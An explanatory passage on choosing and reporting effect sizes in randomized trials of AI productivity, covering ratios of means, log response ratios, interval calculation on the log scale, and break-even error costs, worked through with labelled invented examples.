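- Report the zeros separately. The share of tasks that need human time falls from 100% to 80%, and time on the remaining tasks rises from 60 minutes to 90. In a real trial, the remaining tasks may be harder than average, so the data would only give a range for the effect of AI on them.
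- State how much a change to zero should count. If going from one minute to zero counts as much as halving the time, the example gives 47% less time. Readers can then dispute that value, which the choice of unit would otherwise hide.
- Change the outcome to one with a natural scale. For example, researchers could divide each task's time by a forecast made before the trial, or convert it to a percentile rank.

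The ratio of means is the obvious choice for planning working hours, but reporting the zeros separately is more informative for someone deciding which tasks to hand over to AI completely.

### Pooling studies in ecology

Ecologists often combine experiments that measured different things, such as crop weight in one and the number of seedlings in another. A standard method, from *The Meta-Analysis of Response Ratios in Experimental Ecology* by Hedges, Gurevitch and Curtis (1999), uses the log response ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the treated group's mean to the control group's mean. The ratio has no units, so ecologists can compare it across such experiments.

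The logarithm comes after the averaging, so within each study this is a ratio of means rather than a geometric mean ratio. Its variance (the square of its standard error) is approximately:

v = SD₁² / (n₁ × mean₁²) + SD₀² / (n₀ × mean₀²)

Here 1 stands for the treated group, 0 for the control group, SD for the standard deviation and n for the number of participants. Researchers then average the log ratios, weighting each study by 1/v. These two invented AI trials illustrate the method.

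| Trial | People per group | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | Log response ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 50 | 60 minutes (SD 30) | 45 minutes (SD 30) | −0.288 | 72 |
| Long tasks | 25 | 10 hours (SD 5) | 9 hours (SD 4.5) | −0.105 | 50 |

The weighted average is −0.213, which means 19% less time, with a 95% interval from 3% to 32% less. This calculation assumes AI has the same proportional effect in both trials. If the true effects differ, researchers usually add an estimate of that variation to each v, which makes the weights more equal.

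The ratio of means requires a scale with a true zero, and it becomes unreliable when either mean is close to zero. Psychologists more often pool standardised differences, such as Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Because d also depends on how much results vary within a group, the ratio is the better choice for working times. Standardised differences are more useful for rubric scores, which have no true zero.

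### Guidance written for AI studies

Based on interviews with 16 people who run AI trials, Paskov and colleagues proposed shared conventions for baselines and control groups. These would help especially with ratios, which depend heavily on the baseline. But there is still little guidance on effect-size scales for AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, but no one has yet tested whether they improve research. Its glossary advises against calling a trial an "uplift study", partly because the name doesn't specify the estimand. It recommends instead a description of the design that names the AI system, outcome, population and comparison.

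Guideline 2 is to report the effect in its original units, a standardised effect size (such as Cohen's d or the odds ratio), a 95% interval and a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI had no effect). For the first two, a trial could report "30 minutes less, d = −0.5" and never give a percentage. The guideline also doesn't specify whether a time saving should be a ratio of means or a geometric mean ratio. That choice accounts for the difference between METR's 19% and the 24% in the later re-analysis. Guideline 5 is more helpful here because it is to report each group's mean, standard deviation and size, which are the inputs to the ecologists' formula.

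*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for computing researchers, recommends reporting the absolute effect in natural units first, then the relative effect, the interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the statistical test. Its main example compares two ways of scheduling jobs on a simulated computer. The better one cuts the average delay by 6 units of time (63%) under a light load and by 71 units (92%) under a heavy load. Someone who saw only the percentages would miss that almost all the practical benefit comes under heavy load.

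Krishnamachari doesn't say which kind of average the percentages are. The sample code calculates the percentage reduction for each simulation run and then averages them, which gives a mean of ratios. Suppose the delay falls from 10 to 5 in one run and from 100 to 10 in another. The code would report a 70% reduction, although the average delay falls by 86%, from 55 to 7.5. Readers would then see an absolute effect of 47.5 beside a relative effect of 70% and find that they don't match.

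Lijo's checklist deals with this directly. Its first item asks authors to name the average they used and the tasks and workers it covers. The checklist also asks for the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. If AI saves time but causes more errors, the two can be combined into a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds 3 errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this calculation to a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. AI was therefore worth using only if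 someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. This threshold can be calculated from minutes and percentage points, but not from "30% less time" and "2.6 times as many wrong answers" alone, which is a practical argument for publishing absolute effects.

All three documents therefore fit poorly with Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to make a ratio the main measure of harmful uplift.

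### Intervals for ratios

Statisticians broadly agree that intervals for ratios should be calculated on the log scale and then converted back. Chatfield and colleagues give an example in which 30 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated patients have a bad outcome. The odds ratio is 0.43, and its logarithm is −0.85 with a standard error of 0.30. Converting the log-scale interval back gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.77 for the odds ratio.

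Some software also prints a standard error for the odds ratio itself, here 0.13. An interval of about two standard errors either side of 0.43 runs from 0.18 to 0.68, which excludes 1, the value for no effect. But if the researchers reverse the comparison, the odds ratio is 2.33 and the same method gives an interval from 0.98 to 3.69, which includes 1. When the interval is calculated on the log scale and converted back, reversing the comparison replaces the limits of 0.24 and 0.77 with their reciprocals, so the interval excludes 1 in both directions.

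### Matching the measure to the purpose

The advice on raw results and intervals applies whatever the study is for. The best effect size depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Main measure | Report alongside it | Consensus or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing tools on the same tasks | Total time if there is a known workload; geometric mean ratio if there is no natural baseline | Each tool's time on each task | Disputed since the 1980s |
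| Planning hours | Hours saved and the ratio of means | Average hours in both groups | Broad agreement on the measure; dispute over log regression as a way to estimate it |
| Judging risk | Difference in success rates, multiplied by the number of attempts | Both success rates and a risk ratio | Consensus on giving both effects; dispute over using a ratio as a threshold |
| Pooling studies | Log response ratio for times; log risk ratio or log odds ratio for successes | Means, standard deviations and group sizes, or counts of successes | Working convention for amounts; dispute over successes |
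| Tracking benchmarks | An index based on log-odds for trends; the failure rate where errors are costly | Raw scores and the number of questions | No consensus |

### An invented trial, reported in full

Suppose researchers ask 200 accountants to check one set of accounts each, and randomly choose 100 of them to have AI. Before the trial, the researchers choose the ratio of the two groups' average times as their main measure. An auditor who doesn't know who had AI then looks for errors in the finished work.

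| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Absolute effect (95% interval) | Relative effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 120 minutes (SD 60) | 90 minutes (SD 54) | 30 minutes less (14 to 46 less) | Ratio of means 0.75 (0.64 to 0.87), or 25% less time |
| Geometric mean time | 107 minutes | 77 minutes | | Geometric mean ratio 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83), or 28% less time |
| Work with an error | 16 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 6 points more (5 fewer to 17 more) | Risk ratio 1.38 (0.77 to 2.46) |

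The researchers calculate the interval for the ratio of means with the ecologists' formula. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288 and its standard error is 0.078, so the interval runs from −0.441 to −0.135. Exponentiating the endpoints gives ratios of 0.64 and 0.87, or 13% to 36% less time. Taking reciprocals gives a speed ratio of 1.33, with an interval from 1.14 to 1.55.

A one-sentence summary could read: "Accountants with AI took an average of 90 minutes instead of 120, or 25% less time (95% interval 13% to 36%), and 22% of their work contained an error, compared with 16% without AI (difference 6 percentage points, interval −5 to +17)."

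AI breaks even if an error is as bad as losing 500 minutes (30/0.06), but the trial measured errors much less precisely than time. If AI adds 17 errors per 100 sets of accounts, it is worth using only if an error is less bad than losing about three hours, but if it prevents 5, it is worth using however bad an error is.
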